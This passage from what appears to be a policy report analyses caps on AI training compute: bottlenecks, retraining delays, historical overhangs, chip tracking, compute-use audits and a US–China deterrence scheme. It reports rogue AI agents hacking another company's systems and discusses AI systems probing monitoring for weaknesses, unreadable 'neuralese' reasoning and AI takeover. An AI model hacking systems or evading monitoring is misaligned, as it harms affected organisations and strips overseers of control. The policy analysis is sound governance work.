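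Researchers don't know whether compute would be the limiting factor. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace compute for experiments, and gets opposite answers from two models. In the baseline model, labour replaces compute easily, so AI researchers could accelerate progress without many more chips. In the other, which allows for the rising cost of experiments at the frontier, labour can hardly replace compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also finds the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but it is unclear whether they do.

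A growth cap that doesn't limit chip stockpiles weakens a common reason not to worry about an intelligence explosion, which is that compute would be a bottleneck. If experiments need a lot of compute, a developer with a large stockpile would already have it.

### Work that more chips can't shorten

The most important objection to very fast jumps is that some research has to happen in order, because researchers need the results of one experiment to choose the next. More chips let them run more experiments at once but don't make each one shorter.

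Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models ignore limits on how much research can be done in parallel. They assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. Even an enormous number of today's engineers couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

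AI research has the same problem, and coordination limits it further. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating each other's work and combine what they find. Trammell calls the tools and methods that make this possible, such as systems for managing teams of AI agents, "parallelization technology". If these improve as fast as the supply of AI research grows, the usual predictions hold. If they improve more slowly, an explosion takes longer, and if slowly enough, progress speeds up but doesn't keep accelerating. Trammell still thinks automating research would probably lead to a technological explosion.

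A simple calculation shows what waiting time does to Davidson's figures. Suppose a fraction f of a year-long explosion consists of steps that chips can't shorten, and extra compute speeds up the rest by a factor S. The explosion then lasts

f + (1 − f)/S years.

| Part of the year that chips can't shorten | With the rest 25× faster | With the rest 625× faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 14 hours |
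| 1% | 18 days | 4 days |
| 10% | 50 days | 37 days |
| 30% | 120 days | 110 days |

Unavoidable waiting largely rules out the 600-fold result, because a year of progress can fit into a day only if all the waiting adds up to less than a day. If a tenth of the year is waiting, the explosion takes over a month even with 10,000 times as much compute, and the second hundredfold increase in compute saves less than two weeks. The 25-fold result holds up better, because a few days of waiting make little difference to a two-week explosion. Even if a tenth of the year is waiting, that explosion takes seven weeks, which is still very fast by the standards of governments.

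The true fraction is unknown. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that there is no direct evidence on how much time-consuming processes would hold progress back. The AI Futures Project's factor of five per tenfold increase already allows for diminishing returns, but it implies no upper limit, because each further tenfold increase gives another factor of five. Trammell objects that there is an upper limit at any given moment.

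### The time it takes to train each new model

Training is the most familiar example of work that takes time. Training a model from scratch takes about three months today, and Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much difference it would make if developers had to do this for each new generation.

The simplest version counts how many times the efficiency of AI software must double before the pace of progress doubles. Without retraining, the central estimate is five doublings. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers must also halve training time, which they can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to shorten training runs instead of making models smarter. This raises the total to six, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

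A numerical model of the same process gives a much longer delay. It starts with software improving ten times faster than today and training runs that still last 100 days. In the main case, an explosion that would take five months without retraining takes 16 months with it. If the first run lasts 30 days, retraining roughly doubles the time instead of tripling it. The simple version gives a shorter delay because it assumes that developers have already shortened their runs as progress sped up. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless runs get much shorter first or developers make large gains without retraining.

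A stockpile of chips could shorten the time retraining takes. With 100 times as many chips, a 100-day run would take one day if the work divided perfectly among them, but communication between the chips would make it slower. Better post-training and more efficient inference could also raise capability without a new run from scratch. Retraining time is therefore a good reason to doubt that an explosion could finish within a day, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could finish within a few months.

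The objection is much weaker against the 51-fold jump in the three-year example. That jump needs one training run, and the example already allows 90 days for it. Medium-sized test runs would delay the jump without making it much smaller.

Gan's replay identity also holds, because a replay takes as long as the original path and leaves the same time for every experiment. The faster catch-up after a pause is more open to doubt, especially if the pause is long, because covering 18 months of progress in 3.6 months means doing everything five times as fast on average, including the steps that have to wait for one another.

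Limits on how fast research can go give less protection against stored methods than against stored chips. A developer that has spent three years testing methods in small runs has already waited for many of the results it needs, and it doesn't have to repeat those experiments when the cap ends. The same goes for the methods that Plan A would ban.

Researchers could measure some of this directly. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as making a small language model more efficient to train. At some group size, extra agents would mostly duplicate each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that size changes as the tools improve.

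## Evidence from past delays in AI and other technologies

No developer has worked under a growth cap on AI training, so nobody has seen what happens when one ends. But other technologies have stalled and restarted, and AI has had some delays too. These cases give a rough idea of how much lost progress developers make up afterwards.

### A search through other technologies

In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts looked for overhangs in the history of technology. It went through several hundred graphs of progress, mostly from a database of 135 records of cost and production and from 21 of its own case studies. It searched for cases where something outside the technology, such as a war or a ban, stopped steady progress while an important input kept improving, as chips would for AI. In an overhang, progress would rise quickly back to the old trend once the obstacle was gone.

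The closest match was the land speed record for cars. Progress stopped in 1939, when war production took over industry, and didn't properly resume until 1963. Jet engines were developed in the meantime, but private buyers could hardly get one until airliners began using them in 1958. A jet-powered car first took the record in 1963, and the record rose extremely fast for two years, then stalled again without quite returning to the pre-war trend. Record cars are a hobby for a few enthusiasts with at most tens of millions of dollars, so someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner if the record had been worth more.

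Other candidates were worse:

- Optical cables produced the graph that looks most like the pattern, but the pause came from the technology itself. The next generation of cable needed three improvements at once.
- The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 and then lifted the ban. Good cost data are missing, but people drank less afterwards than before the ban, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.
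- Nuclear power got cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Even people who want looser rules hope for a tenfold fall in cost, while extending the old trend to today would give a millionfold fall. One reader objected that better reactor designs have piled up unused, and that the industry would need years to rebuild its workforce and factories before it could build them.

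AI Impacts concluded that overhang is uncommon, and that after a pause AI progress would more likely resume at its old pace or more slowly. It suggested three reasons. First, governments rarely lift a restriction completely. A 1974 moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments, for example, was replaced by strict guidelines. Second, investors and skilled staff gradually leave a restricted field. Third, the restricted input improves more slowly once its makers lose a major customer.

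Only the first reason applies well to a growth cap. Developers under a cap would still sell AI to customers and buy chips to serve them, so investors, staff and chip makers would have much less reason to leave.

Several hundred graphs are also weaker evidence than they sound. A technology is useful for testing the idea only if something external stopped its progress and was later removed. That has rarely happened, so the real sample is a handful of cases.

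A reply on AI Impacts' blog is that many technologies were limited by research into the technology itself, so no unused progress built up during a pause. AI may instead be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not developers pause. The land speed record, the only case where fast growth followed a pause, supports this because it was limited by engines, which kept improving in the meantime.

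### The dispute over warships

Another reader proposed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great powers built almost no battleships until it lapsed in 1936. The United States entered the Second World War with seven full-size aircraft carriers and one small escort carrier. By 1945 its carrier fleet had grown about eightfold, counting an escort carrier as 30% of a full-size one. In this report's terms, the navy had stored up a better recipe, because aircraft had improved throughout the treaty years and made each carrier more useful.

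The study then checked total tonnage figures for many navies. They seemed to show an overhang for the American navy and possibly the Italian, but not for the other great powers' navies. A naval history blogger persuaded the study's author not to trust any of these figures. They mix warships with support ships and active ships with reserves, and some seem to be wrong by a factor of ten.

Better figures wouldn't settle the argument, because the United States was at war and would have built many ships with or without an earlier treaty. The timing also fits the war better than the treaty. By the disputed figures, American tonnage grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945, starting four years after the limits ended.

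The treaty is more useful as evidence of how countries behave under a limit on size. The United States got better performance out of ships within the weight limits, Britain used a loophole, Italy misreported its ships' weights, and Japan left the treaty when the limits began to constrain it. A growth cap on training compute would encourage all four responses.

### The pre-training slowdown of 2024 and 2025

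AI has already had a slowdown in large training runs, although nobody imposed it. Each of OpenAI's earlier GPT generations was roughly a hundred times larger than the last. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue that trend. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in summer 2025, instead used less compute than GPT-4.5 had a few months earlier.

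One cause was a shortage of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the magazine that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000. On the assumptions used earlier for Anthropic (H100s at 40% of peak speed for 90 days), the run would need about 320,000. OpenAI needed its chips to serve customers and test recipes, and You thought that using half of them on one run for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible".

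The other cause was that, for a while, developers could get comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the cost by applying reinforcement learning to an existing model. GPT-4.5 also disappointed. You believes OpenAI judged it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

Capability growth did not slow when pre-training did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on an index of many benchmarks began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024. As mentioned earlier, OpenAI built o3 on the same base model as GPT-4o, yet *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives o3 a capability score of 149 and GPT-4o a score of 127.

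A cap on pre-training alone would therefore have achieved little in those two years. A cap that also counted post-training would have limited this substitution, and increasingly so over time, because by late 2025 post-training was starting to use about as much compute as pre-training.

### The sudden improvement in 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text before any post-training. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on shared limits based on this measure. The record is also the best public evidence on what follows a slowdown.

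As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, the test looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results:

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ).

This is log-perplexity, and lower is better. The table uses figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column is e^(−L), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens.

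| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to this record for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

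The amount of effective compute this represents depends on c in the loss formula given earlier, L = c + a × C^(−b), where c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. With b at 0.1, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 takes 6 times as much effective compute if c is zero, 33 times if c is 0.4, and about 750 times if c is 0.6. Nobody knows the true value of c, and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki lists this among the measure's problems. The graph therefore can't show whether OpenAI has returned to the path it would have followed without the slowdown.

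### Catch-up or a new trend?

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks the jump was mostly catch-up. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. Then, around March 2026, it had a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A stronger base model followed within five or six months, long enough for a large training run of three or four months. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pre-training problems, used its backlog of methods, and then used the chips it had gained in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but considers this the leading explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

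Part of the 2026 improvement looks like a return to a level OpenAI had already reached in early 2025 with GPT-4.5, a model it didn't build on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years before, and that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. A line through the best score so far at each date would probably bend less sharply than a line through every model's score.

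Pre-training research itself may instead have sped up, perhaps with help from AI. Pachocki thinks a similar wave of advances could come as early as 2027 and, according to Lorica, expects AI to contribute to it. Both explanations could be true, with catch-up accounting for progress in the first months and faster research for progress after that.

The measurement could also be misleading. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The test set is small and comes from OpenAI's own code, so a developer could improve its score just by training on more code. The graph may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. Newer models use longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so without a correction the graph would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the flat stretch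 look flatter than it was.

Some further data would help to separate the explanations:

- **Training compute for each model.** Raschka would like to see the same graph plotted against FLOP. If OpenAI mainly used more chips, the 2026 models should lie further along the old curve. If it mainly used better recipes, they should lie below it.
- **The dates of the methods.** Methods that OpenAI tested in 2024 and first used at full scale in 2026 would be a real backlog. Methods it discovered in 2026 would not.
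- **Other developers' records.** Log-perplexity also falls over time in the curve for Anthropic that Kaplan published in December, but a fall fits either explanation. A sharp bend in early 2026 at a company that had not neglected pre-training would count against catch-up.
- **The next year of results.** At the 2026 rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to the 0.68 to 0.70 range in about five or six months. At the old rate it would take about three years. Catch-up should fade once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

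For now, catch-up seems the better explanation of how the acceleration began, mainly because of Brockman's description and the timing. If that is right, a developer can put two years of stored methods and new chips to use within about half a year, roughly as the three-year example assumed.

The effect on finished models is less clear. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad capability indices show no break in trend to match the one in perplexity. METR suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may already have supplied much of the capability that pre-training had not. In either case, a sudden gain in one input need not produce an equal gain in capability.

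Most of the differences between this episode and a cap lasting years suggest that the cap would lead to a larger jump. OpenAI held back from huge runs because its chips were busy, whereas under a cap, a developer's chips would exceed what the permitted run needs by more each year. OpenAI could also do as much reinforcement learning as it liked, so it had less capability to catch up on than a developer under a cap would.

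### Deliberate pauses in 2026

Developers have also stopped training on purpose. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed a several-week pause in training unreleased models, after incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). These pauses are too short to show up in the public data, since even at the 2026 rate, two weeks of progress amounts to 0.006 in log-perplexity.

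Anthropic moved the start of its next pre-training run from November to January, though not in response to an incident. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment work by then. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei says this research will make up for "some (but far from all) of the delay".

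Lifland's median estimate is a setback of two to three days, which would mean the developer makes up about 95% of the lost time. That estimate assumes that one training run is delayed once and that research continues throughout. By contrast, the AI Futures Project considers a rule under which the developer must wait 60 to 90 days before using each improved model for AI research, and expects it to postpone fully automated AI research by about two months. The rule would apply to every improvement from January 2027, so the developer would never have a chance to catch up.

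Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because they seem to be measuring different things. Suppose Anthropic's training recipes become three times as efficient each year and its number of chips grows 2.5-fold. After a six-week delay, it would have 13% better efficiency and 11% more chips. A run that used both gains in full would take 71 days to reach the effective compute that would otherwise have taken 90. That recovers 19 of the 42 days, which fits "some (but far from all)" for this particular model. Dangerous capabilities may depend more on later models and on the research behind them, which never stopped.

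The pause may have delayed Anthropic by less than six weeks. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether the company, which had released two new models on 9 November, had simply finished one set of runs and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. If so, a quick recovery would be weak evidence about how developers catch up after a delay.

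Even a real six-week delay can't be extrapolated to a cap lasting years. A developer that always made up 95% of lost time would be set back less than two months by a three-year cap, but it would probably recover a smaller share after such a long delay. In six weeks, the models that help Anthropic's researchers fall only slightly behind what they would otherwise have been. Over three years they would fall much further behind, and the developer would also miss practice with large training runs.

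## Rules that limit chip stocks and how chips are used

In the three-year example, spare chips and a longer run accounted for a factor of 17 in the 51-fold jump. A growth cap can't reduce that factor, because it limits only the total, C = N × p × u × s × T. A regulator that wants a smaller reserve has to add rules about the quantities on the right-hand side, mainly the number of chips (N), their speed (p) and the share a developer uses for training (s).

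| Rule | What it limits | What an inspector must see | What can still build up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap that grows as fast as chip stocks | C, but more loosely | Training runs and yearly chip sales | Recipes; any margin that existed at the start stays |
| A register of chips | Nothing by itself, but it makes N and p known | Factories, sales records and data centres | Chips and recipes |
| Audited reports of chip use | Nothing by itself, but they make s and T known | Logs of every job, and idle chips | Chips and recipes |
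| Minimum shares for customers and safety research, or a maximum share for capability research | s | The same logs, and the purpose of each job | Chips that serve customers |
| Data centres that can only run models | s, in a way that is slow to reverse | The equipment in each building | Recipes, training data and held-back models |
| A limit on new chips | N and p | Factories and sales | Recipes and held-back models |

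### A cap that grows as fast as hardware

The margin between the largest training run a developer could do and the largest it is allowed to do stays constant if the allowance (g) grows as fast as the chip stock (h). But a regulator has to choose g in advance. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25 times a year until the end of 2027, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.35 and higher production 1.65. In the year to mid-2026, the stock grew 2.6 times. If the allowance had grown at the forecast rate, the margin would have grown by 16% that year, compared with 65% under Nardo's cap.

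Setting g at 2.25 would make the cap looser than Nardo's. If efficiency triples each year, effective compute would grow by a factor of 6.8 a year, compared with 4.8 under Nardo's cap and 13.5 with no cap. Measured in orders of magnitude, the regulator would give up about a third of the slowdown that Nardo's cap would achieve.

Matching the growth rates also leaves the initial margin unchanged. A company with Anthropic's chips would start with a margin of 31 and still have it ten years later. The regulator could remove this margin by starting the cap 31 times higher, but then the first permitted run would be a burst.

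Governments could instead limit the growth of the chip stock to the rate at which the cap rises. If they held the stock's growth to 1.58 times a year while a dollar bought 49% more performance each year, world spending on AI chips could eventually rise by only about 6% a year. By the same arithmetic, the recent growth of 2.6 times a year corresponds to spending rising by about 74% a year. Chip makers and cloud companies would lose a lot of expected business under such a rule, whereas a cap on training alone would let them keep selling.

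### Finding the chips

To limit chip stocks, a government needs to know where the chips are. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies design AI chips and few factories can make them. Under Plan A, a proposed US–China deal, both governments would tell these firms to supply only licensed customers and would send inspectors to check, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Most existing chips are hard to hide because they are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Inspectors would find most of the rest through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the main manufacturer. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips this way. Each country would then move its chips to licensed data centres that the other may inspect.

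A few companies own most of these chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone about 25%. But regulators could learn little from a register of owners about what a particular developer could train, since developers mostly rent their chips. According to Epoch AI, xAI was the only major company devoted purely to AI that owned most of the compute it used, before SpaceX acquired it. The register would therefore have to record who uses each chip and how long the contract runs.

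The missing 1.5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 comes to 300,000, as many as in Colossus 1. Together, they could do about nine runs of 10²⁶ FLOP every 90 days. The AI Futures Project assumes that a government would hide as many chips as it could. It calculates that a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, as Astral Codex Ten reports.

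Past smuggling suggests that 98.5% may be optimistic. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of all AI chips sold, twice the share Plan A expects to lose. The comparison is a little unfair to Plan A, because American officials couldn't inspect Chinese data centres, and some smuggled chips are probably in sites large enough for inspectors to find. Still, sales records identify only the first buyer, who in these cases wasn't the final user.

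### Checking what the chips do

A chip's location doesn't show whether it is being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. Dean and Larsen propose "verified compute allocation disclosures" to show this. A company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, the type of chip, the hours, the model and the data. Staff and AI classifiers would sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. The company would convert hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-hours, and publish the share of computing used for each kind of work, perhaps every two weeks. It would also estimate its own error rate and describe around 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as unrelated to capability. An outside auditor would check all of this.

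The report would list idle chips on a separate line, covering spares, downtime and new racks that haven't started work. This may be the most useful line for a regulator worried about a burst, because a deliberate reserve of unused chips would show up within weeks. But a developer could still have its suppliers hold the idle chips, so cloud companies would have to report too. For example, the racks that went into warehouses in August belonged to Amazon, so a report from Anthropic or OpenAI would not have included them.

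In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) divides the auditor's work into checking that the visible chips are doing what the company claims and checking that the company has no others. He thinks nearly every way of slowing AI short of switching off the chips depends on both checks. Even a rule that doesn't mention compute, such as a ban on using the newest models for research, fails if the company can break it on unmonitored chips.

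Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to keep the reports accurate under the pressure to cheat that a real slowdown would create. They argue that with further measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a developer with a million H100-equivalents could hide 60,000, enough for almost two runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Such an audit could miss a secret run at the size the cap allows, but it would be very unlikely to miss a run 31 times larger that used all the developer's chips, which is the run that matters most for a burst.

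Dean and Larsen also want companies to publish the figures through a channel that carries penalties for false reporting. They would start with the safety framework that California's law SB 53 requires and move to financial disclosures as soon as possible. That should make executives check their own companies more carefully, but it wouldn't stop an executive willing to lie.

Two rival countries would need stronger proof. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with serious effort, they could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years. One scheme would need special verification hardware in each data centre and a jointly trusted facility that could run checks without exposing either side's secrets. Under Plan A, as described in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, data centres that train frontier models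 would publish what they do, while those that serve customers would stay private. Inspectors would need another way to confirm that a private site wasn't training models.

### Reserving chips for customers and safety research

Once auditors can check how a company divides its compute, a government can set the division by law. An example the AI Futures Project gave in August 2026 would require developers to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

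The safety share is hard to enforce because much research serves both safety and capability, and the company understands that research better than the regulator does. The project would therefore require companies to publish the results and nearly all the code from the 25%, so a company that used it to improve its models would fund all the work but share the benefit with its rivals. Researchers might avoid using their most advanced methods in work they had to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant. For this reason, the project would start the share at about 5% and raise it only if the rule seemed to be working. Even then, the project assumes that the full 25% would advance capability as much as another 5% of compute spent directly on it.

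To verify the customer share, an auditor with about as much access as an employee would check that the customers are real outsiders and that none of their data returns to the developer for training. The project suggests that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

A rule that sets a minimum of compute for safety research but not for customers might not slow development at all. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If the extra safety compute comes from customers, the developer reaches every level of capability on the same date as it would have otherwise. The world can still become safer. In the main case, moving customers' compute into safety research early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25%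 to 14% if the danger was lower to begin with. Cutting capability research as well lowers either probability by at most one more percentage point. But taking the compute only from customers lets the developer's chip stock and recipes grow as fast as before, so it does nothing about a burst.

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed a simpler rule that sets a maximum share for capability research. They illustrate the general idea with a company that lowers this share from 64% to 19%, while customers' share rises from 19% to 51% and the share for research unrelated to capability rises from 4% to 11%. They roughly estimate that a stricter limit of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They say a year is most likely not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and that governments should use the time to set up something more durable, such as Plan A.

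Rules on how chips are used depend on what counts as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* that the definition hardest to cheat would include everything an AI company does. They make exceptions so that companies can still use compute for safety and for customers, but when in doubt they would count too much rather than too little. They would largely ignore jobs that need very little compute. That is reasonable in a rule about compute, but a quarter of the innovations in Barnett's study took a negligible number of operations, so no such rule would limit them.

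A simple equation gives a sense of how much a 15% limit would slow research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Labour here includes work by AI systems. If a company cut its research compute from 64% of its chips to 15% and kept the same labour, progress would slow to (15/64)^0.45 = 0.52 of its earlier speed. The true effect would be larger, because the limit also covers the chips that run AI researchers. Tadepalli uses the model to argue that compute explains more of Anthropic's recent acceleration than METR estimated, and that AI itself explains less than half, compared with METR's estimate of 80%. He considers this a reason to regulate research compute.

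However, 15% is a share of a growing total. If the company's stock of chips grows 2.6-fold each year, after 18 months it will have as much research compute as it had before the rule. Its research compute would then stay about 18 months behind where it would have been without the rule, so a one-year delay to an intelligence explosion seems plausible.

A limit on shares slows research while it is in force, but the developer keeps the other 85% of its chips and can return them to research afterwards. The rule lowers s but not N. It might even increase N, because a company that serves more customers may earn more money to buy chips. If the rule ended suddenly, the company could return from 15% to 64% and multiply its research compute by 4.3. In the August example, going from 5% to 64% would multiply it by almost 13. Chips in large, well-connected clusters could make that switch in hours or days.

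Governments could slow the switch to training by altering data centres so that they can run models but not train them. The AI Futures Project suggests this "inference-only retrofitting" mainly so that rival countries can check on each other. One way to do this might be to remove the fast links that large training runs need. A developer would then need months to bring the chips back into a large run, but could still use them to generate training data and perhaps for much of the work in reinforcement learning.

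The AI Futures Project also admits that most of the delay from a constant share comes while models are still fairly weak. It would rather have the delay later, when the danger is greater and better models could help with safety research. In Gan's earlier results, however, an early pause lowers risk more than a late one. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo compare a limit on research compute with a rule that companies may only use older models for AI research. They rate the compute limit as similar or slightly better, but would ideally have both, because the compute limit works immediately and the rule on older models has more effect in the long term.

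### Growth through chips or through methods

To slow AI progress, Plan A would mostly hold back software and let hardware grow. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents this as a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments would still auction permits for scarce computing and robot capacity to limit how quickly companies could deploy it.

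The safety argument for this order is about what kind of AI it produces. With plenty of chips, developers can get high capability from very large models that write out their reasoning in ordinary language, where people can read it. With few chips, they would face more pressure to use efficient methods such as "neuralese", in which a model reasons in strings of numbers that people can't read. Tom Davidson of Forethought, who criticises Plan A, agrees that this difference is "a big deal". Someone running a secret project can also steal an efficient algorithm much more easily than a data centre.

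Davidson nevertheless leans towards limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly. His main reason is that if the agreement failed, having fewer chips in the world would make an intelligence explosion slower and limit how many companies and countries could start one. To reduce leaks, he suggests improving security, favouring algorithms that work only at large scale, and designing software to run badly on unlicensed chips.

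Davidson also argues that limiting hardware is easier to reverse than letting it grow. If governments limit hardware and then find that they can't make neuralese models safe, they can build more data centres, though this takes time. If they let hardware grow and then find that they can't monitor it, they would have to destroy data centres and chip factories that much of the economy depended on. Davidson isn't sure which order is safer overall, and he suspects that the AI Futures Project isn't sure either.

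A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario proposed a similar idea, which was to let algorithms improve but restrict the supply of chips so heavily that progress slowed anyway. The commenter thought this could often gain 15 to 30 years. A reply called it one of about five plans that could compete with Plan A. Another reader noticed a weakness in Plan A. If governments suppress better algorithms while chips multiply, any breakthrough they fail to prevent will have far more hardware to run on.

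The choice depends partly on whether improving methods takes a lot of compute. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most valuable methods show their advantage only at large scale, a limit on chips also slows software. If Barnett is right that most innovations need little compute, software will keep improving and secret projects will gradually need fewer chips. Davidson's order seems better for the narrower purpose of preventing a burst, because a burst happens when the agreement fails and the benefits of readable reasoning mostly apply while it holds. A growth cap on training alone has the disadvantages of both approaches, because chips and methods can both accumulate under it.

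### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A accepts that its deal would create a huge reserve of chips, and proposes making that reserve too dangerous to use. Under "mutually assured compute destruction", the United States and China could each destroy the other's computing power. Almost all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and American chips would stop working unless they regularly received encrypted messages from China. China's data centres would be in Canada, and its chips would need messages from the United States. If one country caught the other breaking the deal, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres. Each would also put its chip factories and robots where the other could easily attack them, since a country that still had them after an attack could quickly rebuild.

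Davidson has three objections. First, the victim might notice too late. With so many chips available, an intelligence explosion could be over within weeks or even days, so an investigation lasting several days might be too slow. Second, the violator could copy its models and methods to a safe place before losing its data centres. Third, it might have millions of AI systems, each as good as a human expert, looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson proposes that AI systems everywhere refuse to look for such weaknesses, though he notes that people trying to strengthen the monitoring would need the same help.

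The victim might also be unable to act quickly enough. A violator could secretly disable the shut-off mechanism in its chips and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests keeping every country's armed forces away from its own data centres. If a third power such as Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could no longer stop Europe without China's help, and China and Europe could break the deal together.

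Davidson worries most that a country would choose not to retaliate when the other broke the deal. In nuclear deterrence, fear of a counterstrike keeps each country from attacking, but here the same fear would protect the violator. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy American data centres and lose its own in return, or keep its own and join the race. Retaliation would also weaken China's position. In the scenario for 2040, China has a bit more than half as much computing power as the United States. But each country also stores some chips safe from attack, in proportion to what it had before the deal, and if only those survived, China would have a tenth as much as the United States. Both countries would also lose much of their industry, and Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls that threatened far less.

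The AI Futures Project's plans only partly answer these objections. They rely on inspectors and monitoring equipment in every licensed data centre, which would make cheating much harder to hide but doesn't guarantee that anyone would recognise it within hours. As for whether leaders would carry out the threat, Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A would eventually give AI systems final control over such decisions, once researchers were confident that the systems shared human aims, perhaps around 2040. Davidson proposes doing something similar earlier, with highly reliable AI systems that would bomb data centres after a violation without waiting for human approval. Until one of these systems existed, the threat would depend on successive leaders who might not share their predecessors' fear of AI.

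The threat matters much less for a cap within one country, because a national government can send inspectors, impose fines or cut off the electricity. The AI Futures Project adds that national rules probably wouldn't last long enough for the same reserve to build up. It estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States stopped, so an American slowdown could last only about that long without an international agreement. In one year, the margin under Nardo's cap would grow by a factor of 1.6 at recent rates. When such a cap ended, most of the reserve would be chips that companies had before it began.

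### Ending a cap gradually

Lifland warns of bursts when governments finally approve delayed training runs. A gradual end to the cap would spread the increase over several years. Suppose the regulator lets the limit grow by a factor of g′ each year while the developer's chip stock grows by h. A margin of M then disappears after

t = ln M / ln(g′/h) years.

The table assumes that the limit grows by a factor of 4.5 each year, close to the historical growth of training compute. The margin of 17 comes from the three-year example, and the margin of 140 is roughly what a company like Anthropic would have after three years under Nardo's cap.

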